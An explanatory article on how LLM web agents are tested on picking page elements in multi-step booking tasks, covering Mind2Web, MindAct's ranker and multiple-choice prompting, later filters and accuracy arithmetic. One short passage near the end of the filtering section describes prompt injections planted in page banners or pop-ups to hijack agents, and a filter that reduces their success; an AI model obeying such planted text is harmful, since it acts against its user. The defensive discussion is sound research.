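# How LLM web agents are tested on choosing page elements in multi-step booking tasks

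## What the agent is asked to do and where the tasks come from

A web agent is a program in which a large language model operates a website one action at a time. The user states a goal in ordinary words, such as renting a car in Brooklyn for six days, and the agent clicks, types and picks from menus until the task is done. One way to test an agent is to break the task into single decisions. For each decision, the model gets the page, the goal and a list of what has happened so far, and must choose the next element to act on and what to do with it. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the central dataset for this test, which consists of recordings of people carrying out 2,350 tasks on 137 working websites.

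### Pages, elements and steps

Developers write web pages in HTML, a markup language whose building blocks are elements. An element normally has a start tag, which can carry attributes, and an end tag. Text or other elements can go between the tags. For example, a search button might be written as `<button type="submit">Find cars</button>` and sit inside a form element that also holds a text box for the city. When a browser loads the page, it turns the HTML into a tree called the Document Object Model, or DOM, and uses it to draw the page. Each element sits below the element that encloses it, called its parent. People often call every node in the tree an element, but some nodes are pieces of text or attributes, according to MDN's reference page *Document Object Model (DOM)*. A single button on the screen may consist of several nested elements, so a page holds many more elements than a visitor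 would count.

At each step the agent receives the task description, the current page and the action history, which is the list of earlier actions as text. It returns a target element and an operation, and for some operations a value, such as the words to type. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, write this as

a_t = π(s_t, T, {a_1, a_2, …, a_(t−1)})

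where T is the task, s_t the page at step t, π the agent and each a an action. An action is a triple (e, o, v) of element, operation and value. For a text-only model s_t is the HTML; Zheng and colleagues add a screenshot.

One task in *Multimodal Mind2Web*, a later release of the dataset that pairs every page with its screenshot, is to use the United Airlines website to rent a car at Brooklyn Central in New York from April 9 to April 15. The person who recorded the demonstration took seven steps.

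| Step | Element | Operation | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heading "CAR" | CLICK | |
| 2 | Box for the pick-up city or airport | TYPE | Brooklyn Central |
| 3 | Suggestion "Brooklyn - Central (New York), US" | CLICK | |
| 4 | Text box "Pickup" | CLICK | |
| 5 | Calendar button for Sunday, April 9, 2023 | CLICK | |
| 6 | Calendar button for Saturday, April 15, 2023 | CLICK | |
| 7 | "Find cars" button | CLICK | |

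The task description mentions neither a calendar nor the need to confirm a suggestion after typing, so the agent has to infer both from the page. The recording also stops at the search, so nobody chooses or pays for a car, even though the task description refers to renting.

### Earlier test environments

Researchers trained agents to use websites for some years before they used language models, mostly on small pages made for the purpose. In *World of Bits*, Shi, Karpathy and colleagues (2017) had agents use low-level mouse and keyboard actions, and they saved the traffic of real websites so that others could repeat the tests offline. A set of miniature tasks called MiniWoB came from that work. The Farama Foundation's *Environments List* includes "book-flight" and "choose-date" among the original tasks, along with others such as finding the centre of a circle.

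In *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (2018), Liu, Guu and colleagues extended the set to MiniWoB++. Each task ran in a window of 160 by 210 pixels. In their experiments, the agent could click an element or type a string copied from the goal, and each attempt ended with a reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure. Finding the right element on so small a page was less difficult than finding, by trial and error, a whole sequence of actions that earned the reward, since one wrong click could ruin the attempt. With ten or fewer demonstrations per task, their system solved most of the MiniWoB tasks they tried, and it succeeded every time at filling in a form whose layout changed. They also trained it on Alaska Airlines' mobile flight-booking form, so booking was a test case well before Mind2Web. The simulated flight-booking page in *Learning to Navigate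 the Web* (2019) had about 100 elements.

*WebShop* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) came closer to ordinary use by simulating an online shop with 1.18 million products from amazon.com and collecting 12,087 written shopping requests. The shop had only four types of page: search, results, item and item details. On the search page the agent could only enter a query, and on the others it could only choose a button. Models received a simplified text version of each page. The best model completed 29% of the requests, compared with 59% for human experts.

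WebShop scored only the purchase, not the steps that led to it. A request with two attributes, one option and a price limit sets four conditions, and a product of the right type that meets three of them earns 0.75. The agent could earn full marks with a different product from the one the request's author had in mind. Mind2Web did not give agents this freedom, because a real website has no hidden product table that a program could use to check the result.

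Mind2Web's pages are more realistic than those in earlier benchmarks. Deng and colleagues count an average of 1,135 elements per page, against 28 in MiniWoB++ and 38 in WebShop. The tasks average 7.3 actions, compared with 3.6 in MiniWoB++ and 11.3 in WebShop, so the new difficulty lay in the pages, which were larger and came from 137 separately designed websites. In the cleaned version of the data, Zheng and colleagues found that a page's HTML averages between roughly 91,000 and 129,000 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads), depending on the part of the dataset. Deng and colleagues judged it infeasible or too expensive to give a large model the whole page, so a small ranking model first cuts each page down to a list of candidate elements.

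The older environments are still in use. *Coarse-to-Fine Grounded Memory for LLM Agent Planning* (2025) uses WebShop as a benchmark, and Hugging Face's *BrowserGym Environment* documentation describes training agents on MiniWoB++ before evaluating them on realistic sites.

### Collecting the tasks

Deng and colleagues divided five broad domains (Travel, Shopping, Service, Entertainment and Information) into 31 narrower ones and picked three to five websites popular in the United States for each of the 31. They hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to invent realistic tasks for individual sites. Each worker saw ten tasks written by ChatGPT for inspiration and was told not to copy them. The researchers rejected proposals that were too similar to them.

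The proposals had to state a goal without saying how to reach it. "What is the weather for New York tomorrow?" qualifies, but an instruction to type the city into the location field, press search and open tomorrow's tab does not. The goals can still be detailed. In one example on Ohio State University's *Mind2Web* project page, the goal is a round trip between Mumbai and London for two adults and a twelve-year-old in premium economy, and the agent should look through the calendar if there is no such flight.

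The same workers then demonstrated their tasks with a tool the researchers had built on Playwright, a software library for controlling a browser. Each worker first explored the site and practised without being recorded, then went back to the homepage and undid any changes. During the recorded demonstration, when the worker clicked an element, the tool highlighted it and blocked the click. The worker then chose an operation in a second window, and the tool carried it out in the browser. This slow procedure gives every step an unambiguous element and operation, which together form the recorded action later used as the answer key. Workers earned $0.80 for each approved task, plus $0.05 for a round of proposals, and the researchers estimated the hourly pay at $10.10.

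Finally, the authors checked all 2,411 demonstrations themselves. They discarded 61, removed unnecessary steps from 187 of the remaining 2,350, and edited the task description in 390, about one in six, to better match the recorded actions. These edits make the scoring fairer, since an agent can hardly guess a filter that the goal leaves out, but they probably also make some goals more explicit than a real user's request would be. The authors also standardised where recordings end, so if the task was to find an item, the recording ends at the search results. They acknowledge that the sites are mostly in English and for American users, and that Mechanical Turk workers may handle websites better than most people.

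### Three operations, and bookings that nobody made

The demonstration tool offered six choices: Click, Type, Hover, Press Enter, Click (Fake) and Ignore, which was for a wrongly selected element. The finished dataset has three operations, CLICK, TYPE and SELECT, and only the last two carry a value. Deng and colleagues merged Hover and Press Enter into CLICK to avoid ambiguity. The OSU NLP Group, which publishes the data, keeps the original label in a separate field and marks it as unused.

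The merger makes the test simpler but somewhat less realistic. A CLICK in the answer key may stand for a key press that a real browser would need to submit a form, and a model that answers CLICK still gets credit. The tool recorded SELECT only when the worker clicked an HTML `select` element, the browser's built-in drop-down menu. Many sites build their menus out of other elements, and choosing from those counts as CLICK, as does the confirmed suggestion in step 3 of the Brooklyn recording. The right operation therefore depends partly on how a developer wrote the menu, which a visitor can't tell from the screen.

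Workers were using live websites, where making a real appointment or posting a comment would have affected other people. For such steps, they chose Click (Fake), which recorded an ordinary click without executing it. A booking task can therefore include the final booking click even though no booking was made.

Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent that predicts Click (Fake) could stop and ask its user for confirmation. The published data do not obviously support this. According to the OSU NLP Group's description, the extra labels in the original-operation field are for hovering and pressing Enter, and a fake click looks like any other CLICK. A model can therefore score well on the test without being able to tell a harmless click from a binding one.

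The researchers also kept interruptions out of the recordings. They chose only websites that their tool could access without problems, and workers closed pop-up windows and solved CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out) during the unrecorded practice round. In the final check, the researchers deleted any remaining steps of this sort. The test therefore doesn't cover such obstacles, which the researchers concede are a significant part of the real web.

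### New tasks, new websites, new domains

The dataset has 1,009 training tasks and three test splits, each less similar to the training data than the one before. Cross-Task uses new tasks on websites that appear in training. Cross-Website uses new websites from domains that appear in training. Cross-Domain uses tasks from two domains, Information and Service, that the researchers excluded from training entirely.

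| Split | What is new | Tasks, 2023 release | Tasks, cleaned release | Steps, cleaned release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | | 1,009 | 1,009 | 7,775 |
| Cross-Task | The task | 252 | 177 | 1,339 |
| Cross-Website | The website | 177 | 142 | 1,019 |
| Cross-Domain | The whole domain | 912 | 694 | 4,060 |

The cleaned figures come from *Multimodal Mind2Web*. People checked that the target elements in its test splits were visible and that the pages displayed correctly. The number 177 appears for two different splits by coincidence.

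Deng and colleagues give 73 websites for Cross-Domain, which is most likely a mistake. Of the 137 sites in total, the training part has 73 and Cross-Website has another 10, which leaves 54. Zheng and colleagues list 53 for Cross-Domain in the cleaned version.

Mind2Web files airlines under Travel, which is one of its training domains. Flight searches and rentals on airline sites therefore appear in the Cross-Task and Cross-Website splits, and the Cross-Domain split barely tests them. The splits are meant for models trained on Mind2Web's training set. For a general-purpose model without that training, the tasks in all three splits are new, so differences between its scores reflect the difficulty of the pages more than any failure to generalise.

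### Snapshot evaluation

For each step, the dataset stores the page as it was just before the recorded action. Snapshot evaluation tests the model on these saved pages one step at a time and supplies the recorded action history, so the model's earlier answers don't affect its later inputs.

Suppose the model picks the wrong text box at step 2 of the Brooklyn task. The model fails that step, but at step 3 it still receives the page on which the demonstrator had typed "Brooklyn Central" into the right box, with a history that lists this as done. The task therefore amounts to seven separate questions, and the three cleaned test splits together contain 6,418 such questions.

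The test uses saved pages from the one path that the demonstrator took, so if the model clicks elsewhere, there is usually no page to show it. But using saved pages also means that no agent can book anything by accident, and that a model tested today gets the same pages as one tested in 2023, even if the airline has since redesigned its site.

The supplied history makes the test easier than real use in some ways, because mistakes do not accumulate and earlier actions hint at the next one. After a click on the "Pickup" box, for example, a model can guess that a date comes next. But the test can also be harsher, because a model that enters the dates first gets the step wrong if the demonstrator began with the city, even if the form would accept either order. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mark valid solutions as wrong, and they name testing on live websites, with human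 assistance, as a promising next step.

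## How a page of a thousand elements is reduced to fifty candidates

Along with the dataset, Deng and colleagues published a method called MindAct, which shrinks each page before a large language model chooses from it. Fixed rules remove elements that are invisible or uninformative. A small trained model, the ranker, then scores the remaining elements, and the 50 with the highest scores become the candidates. Finally, a program cuts the page down to the candidates and their surroundings. If any of these steps removes the target element, the large model can't choose it.

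### Cleaning the page

Much of a page's HTML is useless to a visitor who wants to rent a car. For example, some elements only arrange others on the screen, and some menus stay hidden until a visitor opens them. The cleaning rules keep an element only if it is visible and seems meaningful based on its attributes, text and surrounding elements.

The filtering rules reduce the average page from 1,135 elements to 580. In the training data they keep the target element 94.7% of the time, so about one target in nineteen is removed before any model processes the page. Deng and colleagues give no such figure for the test splits. Such rules probably fail most often on elements like a bare calendar icon, which has a function but no text.

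### Scoring every element

The ranker is DeBERTa-v3-base, a language model with 86 million parameters that scores text instead of writing it. For each element, it receives two pieces of text. The first, the query, combines the task description with the list of previous actions. The second describes the element by its tag, its text, its most informative attributes, and the text of its parent and children. At the last step of the Brooklyn task, the query would contain the rental request and the six earlier actions, and one of the several hundred element descriptions would be for the "Find cars" button. The parent's text probably helps the ranker distinguish two boxes that have the same label and differ only in the form that contains them.

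The ranker takes the query and the description together as a single input, an arrangement known as a cross-encoder, and returns a number z, called a logit. A sigmoid function turns z into a value between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For training, Deng and colleagues paired the query with the recorded element, labelled y = 1, and with elements sampled at random from the same page, labelled y = 0. (They also gave the label 1 to elements that they counted as equivalent to the recorded one.) The loss is binary cross-entropy, which for one pair is

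L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Suppose the ranker returns z = 2, so p is about 0.88. If the element is the target, the loss is only 0.13, but if it is a random element, the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the ranker to reduce the average loss. At test time the ranker scores every element on the cleaned page, and the 50 with the largest z become the candidates. Ranking by p would select the same 50 because the sigmoid preserves the order.

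Random negatives are mostly easy to tell from the target. On a page with 580 elements, a random draw is far more likely to be a footer link than the return-date box next to the pick-up-date box, so training rarely requires the ranker to distinguish between close neighbours. This may partly explain why the ranker is much better at shortlisting elements than at choosing the right one. In the Cross-Task split, its top 50 contained the target on 88.9% of steps, but when Deng and colleagues used the ranker alone to choose the element, it was right on 26.8%.

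### Rebuilding a short page

Fifty elements without any context would be hard to interpret, so the last part of the filter prunes the DOM tree around them. Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Observation Reduction for Web Agents*, describe a version of the pruning rule based on the MindAct code. Their program keeps:

- the selected elements;
- all their ancestors, up to the root of the page;
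- their descendants, down to five levels and with at most 50 children per element;
- up to three siblings on either side.

When the program deletes any other element, it first moves that element's children up to the parent, so the tree stays in one piece.

If the "Pickup" text box is a candidate, for example, MindAct also keeps the form around it and, most likely, its label and the box beside it. The large model therefore receives more than 50 elements, but it can choose only among the candidates, which MindAct presents as multiple-choice options, a few at a time.

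### How often the target survives

Recall@k is the share of steps on which a correct element is among the k highest-ranked candidates. The table lists Recall@50 and the element accuracy of MindAct's best model, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 XL. The last column is element accuracy divided by Recall@50, which estimates how often the model chooses correctly when a correct element is among the 50 candidates.

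| Split | Recall@50 | Element accuracy | Estimated accuracy when the target is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Task | 88.9% | 55.1% | 62% |
| Cross-Website | 85.3% | 42.0% | 49% |
| Cross-Domain | 85.7% | 42.1% | 49% |

Recall@50 sets an upper limit on accuracy in every later stage. On 11.1% of Cross-Task steps, the right element isn't on the list, so even a perfect chooser would fail. The most accurate answer on such a step is "None of the above", which can't match the recorded element because it names no element.

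The ceiling is lower for whole tasks. If misses were independent, the target would be on the list at every step of a seven-step task only about 44% of the time (0.889 to the seventh power). Misses probably cluster on difficult pages, which would make the true figure higher.

The estimates in the last column are approximate. Deng and colleagues average element accuracy within each task before averaging across tasks, but they don't explain how they averaged recall. They also don't say whether Recall@50 includes the targets that cleaning removed. If it leaves them out, and cleaning removes the same share of targets from the test splits as from the training data, the Cross-Task ceiling is nearer 84% (0.947 × 88.9) and the chooser's accuracy nearer 65%.

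Under either reading, most errors happen after the filter. The best model falls 45 points short of perfect element accuracy on Cross-Task, and the filter accounts for 11 to 16 of those points. Unfamiliar websites also seem to reduce the chooser's accuracy more than the filter's recall. From Cross-Task to Cross-Website, recall drops by less than four points, while the chooser's estimated accuracy drops by about thirteen.

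### A cheaper ranker

A cross-encoder is slow because it has to process the query again with every element, several hundred times per step. In *WebLINX*, a benchmark of website navigation through dialogue, Lù, Kasner and Reddy (2024) replaced it with a method they call Dense Markup Ranking. A model turns the query and each element into separate vectors, and the element's score is the cosine similarity between the two. If the query has length s and the element length c, the computation for a pair grows with s² + c² instead of (s + c)². Encoding the query only once per step probably saves more computation.

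The model compresses the query and the element into separate vectors before comparing them, so it can no longer compare their individual words. This could make it less accurate, but the loss seems small in practice. After fine-tuning, a compact model called MiniLM came close to the DeBERTa cross-encoder on Recall@10, and Lù and colleagues adopted it for their benchmark.

### Steward, and parts that work better alone

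Other teams used general-purpose language models to filter elements instead of training a ranker. In *STEWARD* (Tang and Shin, 2024), a vision model receives a screenshot and suggests the next action in words, such as clicking "Camping" in the navigation bar. A program discards every element that a user can't interact with, then keeps only those whose text matches words from the suggestion. On one page of an outdoor shop, these two steps reduced 4,564 elements to 371 and then to 29. A language model then proposes 15 of the remaining elements, and a further query picks one of them and an operation to perform on it.

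Tang and Shin tested Steward's components separately and then together, which helps show where the system loses accuracy. With only three to five options, GPT-4 picked both the right element and the right operation 81.44% of the time. In the complete pipeline, the figure was 46.55% to 48.50%, depending on the Mind2Web split.

Most of this gap comes from the filter, which kept the target on only 58.14% to 63.98% of steps, depending on the split. Dividing overall accuracy by this retention rate for each split suggests that the rest of the system was right on roughly 75% to 80% of the steps where the target survived, which is close to GPT-4's accuracy in isolation. Tang and Shin also report that cleaning kept the target on 82.64% of pages, but they do not reconcile the two retention figures. On live websites, 18 of their 30 test tasks failed, and they attribute six of the failures to filtering.

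The chooser can do very well when tested alone while the system as a whole misses half the steps. The size of the gap depends on the filter. Steward's severe filter reduced the median page to about 1,400 tokens, compared with 17,000 for the cleaning method of Deng and colleagues. This made each query cheaper and each choice easier, but it also put Steward's ceiling more than 20 points below MindAct's.

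### Prune4Web, and a program that scores the page

In *Prune4Web* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the language model that does the filtering never receives the HTML. A planning model first turns the task and a screenshot into a sub-task, such as finding the destination field and typing "NYC". The filtering model turns the sub-task into weighted keywords, which a Python program uses to score the page's elements. The program is a fixed template and the model supplies only the keywords and weights, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as generating a scoring program.

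For each keyword that matches one of an element's attributes, the program adds

w × α × β

to the element's score. Here w is the keyword's weight, α is higher for closer matches, and β is higher for visible text than for technical attributes such as an element's class. In the version that Enomoto and colleagues rebuilt for their comparison, an exact match has α = 1 and a phrase inside a longer text has α = 0.8, while visible text has β = 1. With the keyword "find cars" at weight 40, a button reading "Find cars" would score 40, and a link reading "Find cars near you" would score 32. The 20 highest-scoring elements go on to the model that makes the choice.

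Zhang and colleagues tested the filter on 1,101 steps, with the correct sub-task supplied for each. The table shows recall, in percent, for MindAct's ranker and for their own method with three models writing the keywords.

| Filter | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prune4Web, GPT-4o | 51.41 | 76.75 | 82.29 | 85.56 |
| Prune4Web, GPT-4o mini | 51.04 | 79.02 | 84.38 | 89.19 |
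| Prune4Web, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 0.5B | 74.30 | 93.55 | 95.64 | 97.55 |
| MindAct's ranker | 51.10 | 87.48 | 94.20 | 97.15 |

A fine-tuned model with half a billion parameters beat GPT-4o by a wide margin, so fine-tuning mattered more than size. The smaller model's advantage over MindAct's ranker is large for very short candidate lists but nearly disappears at 20 candidates.

Zhang and colleagues highlight a different result. A fine-tuned model with three billion parameters found the right element on 46.80% of these steps when it received the whole HTML, and on 88.28% when it received the pruned list. This is good evidence that a small model benefits from a short list. It says much less about how well the filter would do in use, because the test was favourable to it in several ways:

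- GPT-4o wrote the sub-tasks with the target element in front of it, so the wording may give the answer away.
- The researchers removed steps on which the annotated keywords failed to put the target in the top 20, and these are the steps that keyword scoring handles worst.
- The test steps came from Mind2Web's training set, so a ranker trained on that set may have met them before.

This test is easier than Cross-Task. MindAct's ranker gets 97.15% recall with 20 candidates here, but only 88.9% with 50 on Cross-Task. When the planner had to write its own sub-tasks on Cross-Task, Prune4Web's element accuracy was 46.0% with separately trained models and 58.4% with one model trained for all the roles.

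Zhang and colleagues also tried the filter on live websites. It raised GPT-4o mini's completion rate from 26.3% to 31.6% and left GPT-4o's at 42.1%. They describe a sample of 30 tasks, but these percentages match whole numbers of tasks out of 19, not 30, so GPT-4o mini may have completed only one more task with the filter.

### Speed, and what a filter needs to keep

A filter is of little use to someone waiting for a booking if it takes more time than it saves. Enomoto and colleagues timed eleven methods, including the full page and a random selection as baselines. On pages from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the ServiceNow platform, keyword search took 0.12 seconds per page and a version of Dense Markup Ranking with a newer model took 2.95 seconds. Prune4Web took 28 seconds, and having a large model list the relevant elements from the full HTML took 106. These times depend on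 the hardware and on the very large model they used for filtering, so a small fine-tuned model should be faster. In some settings, though, the two slowest filters made the agent slower than it was with no filter.

Enomoto and colleagues also measured filtering quality without relying on one recorded element. They took successful runs and removed pieces of the page until they found a minimal set without which the agent failed. They then counted how often each filter kept the whole set. This measure, which they call coverage, predicted how filters ranked by actual success well on WorkArena (a rank correlation of 0.89) and somewhat less well on WebLINX (0.71).

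A filter needs to keep different information on different benchmarks. Removing all text lowered coverage by 59.5% on WebLINX but by 30.5% on WorkArena, where technical attributes such as an element's value and id mattered more. Accordingly, keyword search did about as well as vector-based ranking on WebLINX but worse on WorkArena. Enomoto and colleagues also describe a case where the rankers missed an interactive element because its text shared no words with the goal, while a simple rule about page structure kept it. A ranker with a high Recall@50 on Mind2Web may therefore not work on, say, a company's internal travel-booking system.

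### Longer lists and harder choices

One obvious way to lose fewer targets is to keep more candidates. But a longer list also contains more elements that could be mistaken for the target. For a list of length k,

element accuracy ≈ Recall@k × accuracy of the choice when the target is among the k

so lengthening the list pays only if recall rises by a larger factor than the accuracy of the choice falls.

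How much a longer candidate list helps depends on the ranker. When Tang and Shin had GPT-3.5 Turbo propose elements, recall was 50.75% with five proposals and 74.37% with 25. If a model picks the right element 81% of the time when it is among the five, that accuracy could fall as low as 56% with 25 before the longer list did worse overall. A longer list helps far less when the ranker is good. On the Prune4Web test, going from 10 to 20 candidates raises the recall of MindAct's ranker only from 94.20% to 97.15%, so a drop in choice accuracy from 80% to 77.5% would cancel the benefit.

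How much the ranker's recall matters depends on the model that chooses among the candidates. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their test in which the target was always among 20 candidates. GPT-4o chose correctly on 82.83% of steps and GPT-4o mini on 75.39%. Qwen2.5-VL 7B without fine-tuning chose correctly on only 12.08%, so better recall would help it little.

Deng and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the top 10 candidates to save money, while the smaller models got 50. This capped GPT-4's accuracy below the 88.9% reported for the ranker, so its MindAct scores somewhat understate what it could have done with the same 50.

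### Whether long context windows remove the need to filter

Many models can now process the average Mind2Web page whole, although *Weasel* (2026) points to a dataset in which a single page state can reach 180,000 tokens, more than most training and inference setups allow. It is more interesting to ask whether these models perform better when given the whole page.

Strong models often do better with a page's full HTML than with a reduced version. In *Read More, Think More*, Enomoto, Obara and colleagues (2026) gave agents either the full HTML of WorkArena pages or the accessibility tree, a compact version of the page made up mainly of its interactive elements. GPT-5.1's input averaged 6,720 tokens with the tree and 56,653 with the HTML.

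| Model | Tasks completed, accessibility tree | Tasks completed, full HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning effort | 49.1% | 57.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high reasoning effort | 46.7% | 38.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |

With full HTML, gpt-oss-20b much more often named elements that did not exist, while the stronger models made fewer clicks that another element blocked, perhaps because the HTML included information about which elements lay on top.

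GPT-5.1 gained most from full HTML when filtering and sorting lists, which resembles looking through flight results. It did slightly worse at filling in forms, and its performance hardly changed when ordering from a catalogue. The experiment compared full HTML with an accessibility tree, not with a list of 50 candidates chosen for the task, so it doesn't directly show that MindAct's filter would hurt a strong model.

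A later comparison of eleven methods by the same group comes closer to that question because it includes filters that select elements for the task. The agents ran on two newer open-weight models, Qwen3.5-122B and MiniMax-M2.5, and unfiltered HTML gave the highest success rate of all 32 configurations. The most practical filter was a short pruning program that the group had optimised for the benchmark. With Qwen3.5-122B, it cut the time per step from 65.7 to 30.2 seconds and kept 84% of the original success rate. Filtering therefore mainly made these models faster, with some loss of accuracy, whereas it made the task feasible for the Flan-T5 models of 2023.

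Cost remains a reason to filter. In *FocusAgent*, Kerboua, Omidi Shayegan and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on 330 WorkArena tasks. With almost untrimmed accessibility trees, it completed 53.6% of the tasks for $55.60. A keyword search that removed about a third of each tree cut the cost to $34.30, with 53.3% success. Removing more than half cut it to $23.30, but success fell to 45.8%.

Security is another reason to filter pages, because they can contain prompt injections, which are instructions planted to hijack an agent, for instance in a banner or pop-up. Kerboua and colleagues had a smaller language model select the relevant lines of the page, and a variant of this filter made such attacks succeed much less often while preserving performance on pages without attacks. The protection depends on how well the filtering model works, since that model has to process the planted text itself to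 leave it out.

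## How the choice is put to the model

After the filter has cut a page down to 50 candidates, the large model must choose one element and one operation. In MindAct, it does this by answering a series of multiple-choice questions, each with a few elements and the option "None of the above". Deng and colleagues give an example in their appendix in which a user wants to rent a minivan. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) reprint it with a small addition in *AgentBench*, a benchmark that tests 27 language models in eight environments.

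### The rental-car prompt

The prompt begins by describing the model as an assistant that is good at website design and navigation. It then gives an excerpt of the page as shortened HTML. In this example, the page is from the car-rental company Enterprise, and the printed part shows a menu with entries such as "Car Sales" and "Buy A Car". The task follows, which is to find a minivan in Brooklyn from April 5th to April 8th for a 22-year-old renter.

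The action history has two lines, each giving an element's role and label, followed by an arrow and the operation. They show that the demonstrator typed "Brooklyn" into the search box for the pick-up and return location, then clicked the suggestion "Brooklyn, NY, US". The model doesn't receive any earlier pages, so these lines are its only record of the previous steps.

Finally, the prompt asks for the next action and lists four options.

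| Option | Element | Why it is right or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | None of the above | Wrong, because D is a suitable next step |
| B | Menu block that starts with "Buy A Car" | Wrong, because the user wants to rent |
| C | "Enterprise Fleet Management" | Wrong, because this is a service for companies with many vehicles |
| D | Button for the selected pick-up date, 03/19/2023 | Right, because the location is set and the dates are not |

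The expected reply is "Answer: D" and, on a second line, "Action: CLICK". For typing or selecting, the model adds a third line with the value.

Option D is easy to miss because its button shows March 19th, presumably the site's default, while the user wants April 5th. A model that searches the options for April 5th won't find it and may choose None. To choose D, it has to infer that clicking the wrong date probably opens a calendar where it can pick the right one. The renter's age and the type of car don't matter for this step.

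Each element in the options has a number, such as `id=2` for the date button, that also marks it in the page excerpt. The model can use this number to find the element's surroundings, which helps because the options contain only the beginning of each element's HTML.

The instruction to choose A if the correct action is "not in the page above" is slightly misleading, because A is the right answer whenever the correct element is not among the options. The excerpt also includes neighbours of the options, so the correct element can appear in the excerpt without being an option.

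The prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 contains three worked examples, with answers, before the real question. The minivan question is the last of these examples. The first is about a restaurant booking, and its answer is C, with the operation SELECT and the value "Pickup". The second is about comparing air fares, and its answer is None. Option C in that example is a block with the label "Dates*" and a button for clearing dates, which looks plausible once the two airports have been filled in. So the examples also show the model that it shouldn't accept an element merely because it is related to the task. The Flan-T5 models learned the format from the training set instead.

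### Five candidates at a time

MindAct shuffles the 50 candidates and divides them into ten groups of five. For each group, the model answers one question by picking an element or None. If it picks elements from more than one group, the program puts those elements into new groups and asks again. This repeats until only one element is left, which becomes the answer, or the model picks None for every group.

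The first round takes 10 questions. At most ten elements can win, which makes two new groups and two more questions. At most two elements can win those, and one last question decides between them:

10 + 2 + 1 = 13

A step takes 10 questions if the first round leaves one winner or none, and 11 if it leaves two to five. The seven-step Brooklyn task from the first section takes between 70 and 91 questions in total. GPT-4 received only ten candidates per step, so it needed just two or three questions per step.

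When only one group contains an acceptable element, None is the right answer to nine of the ten first-round questions. Many steps have several acceptable elements, because Deng and colleagues also accept elements such as text nested inside the right button. If a step has two and the program distributes them at random, they land in different groups about 92% of the time, and None is then right for eight of the ten questions. When the ranker has missed every acceptable element, None is right for all ten.

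The first round therefore mostly tests whether the model can reject a whole group, which is often hard for language models. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), models answered general multiple-choice questions less accurately when "None of the above" was the correct answer. Fine-tuning raised their accuracy on these questions to 57.7%, still well below their accuracy on ordinary ones.

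The difficulty depends heavily on the other options. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a test in which "None of the above" replaced every correct option in a list. Models chose it for 93% to 100% of the lists when the remaining options were random. When the remaining options were the original wrong answers, which were written or selected to fit the question, models chose it for 79% to 88% of the lists in one dataset and only 7% to 37% in another, about cases at the European Court of Human Rights. MindAct's groups are probably between these two kinds of list in difficulty, because the program forms them at random but only from elements that the ranker has already scored as relevant.

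### How an early mistake spreads

A model can go wrong in the first round by rejecting the target or by picking something from a group that doesn't contain it. Suppose that exactly one of the 50 candidates is acceptable, and that the model picks it with probability 0.9 when it is in the group and wrongly picks something from any other group with probability 0.1.

The chance that all nine other groups come back empty is 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 0.39. In that case the target wins at once if the model has picked it. Otherwise, the target has to win again against the other winners. If the model's accuracy is still 0.9 there, the overall chance of choosing the target is

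0.9 × (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.9) ≈ 0.84

But later questions are likely to be harder, because every competing element has already been chosen from a group. The table shows the overall chance of success for two levels of later-round accuracy and two rates of wrong picks, with first-round accuracy fixed at 90%.

| Wrong picks from groups without the target | Later rounds 90% accurate | Later rounds 70% accurate |
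|---|---|---|
| 10% | 84% | 73% |
| 30% | 81% | 64% |

Wrong picks do little damage as long as the model can correct them later. Rejecting the target does more damage because the program never brings it back. If first-round accuracy is 90%, total accuracy can't exceed 90%, however well the model does in later rounds. Including the ranker's 88.9% recall on new tasks lowers the total from 84% to 75%.

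MindAct's best model chose correctly on an estimated 62% of the new-task steps where the target was among the candidates. By the same arithmetic, if it wrongly picked an element from one in ten groups without the target, it would need about 74% accuracy on each question that included the target to reach that figure. Its accuracy on single questions was therefore probably higher than its overall score.

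If the ranker has missed the target, the model should ideally answer with a rejection all ten times. Under the assumptions above, this happens only 35% of the time. In another 39% of cases, the model picks exactly one wrong element, and the program accepts it without prompting the model again. The step fails either way in snapshot evaluation. On a live website, an agent that accepts the wrong element would click it, but an agent that rejects everything could still scroll, wait or ask the user.

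### Choosing an element, writing it out or scoring it

Deng and colleagues compared multiple choice with two simpler formats. In classification, the ranker's highest-scoring element was the answer. In generation, a fine-tuned Flan-T5 base model received an excerpt of the page and wrote out the target element as text. The multiple-choice version also used a fine-tuned Flan-T5 base model. The table gives element accuracy.

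| Format | Model size | New tasks | New websites | New domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification by the ranker | 86 million | 26.8% | 21.6% | 24.5% |
| Generation | 220 million | 20.2% | 13.9% | 14.2% |
| Multiple choice | 220 million | 43.6% | 32.1% | 33.9% |

Multiple choice more than doubled the same model's accuracy. It also raised operation F1 on new tasks from 52.0 to 76.8, even though the model wrote out the operation in both formats. A likely reason is that a model that picks the wrong element often picks an operation to fit it.

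Deng and colleagues had expected models to do better when choosing an element than when generating one. They cite earlier research, including a 2022 paper by three of the team, which suggested that models trained to discriminate between options need fewer examples and generalise better than models trained to generate. Needing fewer examples mattered because Mind2Web has only 1,009 training tasks. Another reason to prefer choice is that a model that writes out an element can produce text that matches nothing on the page, or that matches the wrong one of two similar buttons, whereas a letter always refers to a real element.

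The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answer format, though. With multiple choice, the model looks at parts of the page ten or more times, considering only a few elements each time. Some of the gain could come from this extra computation and the shorter lists.

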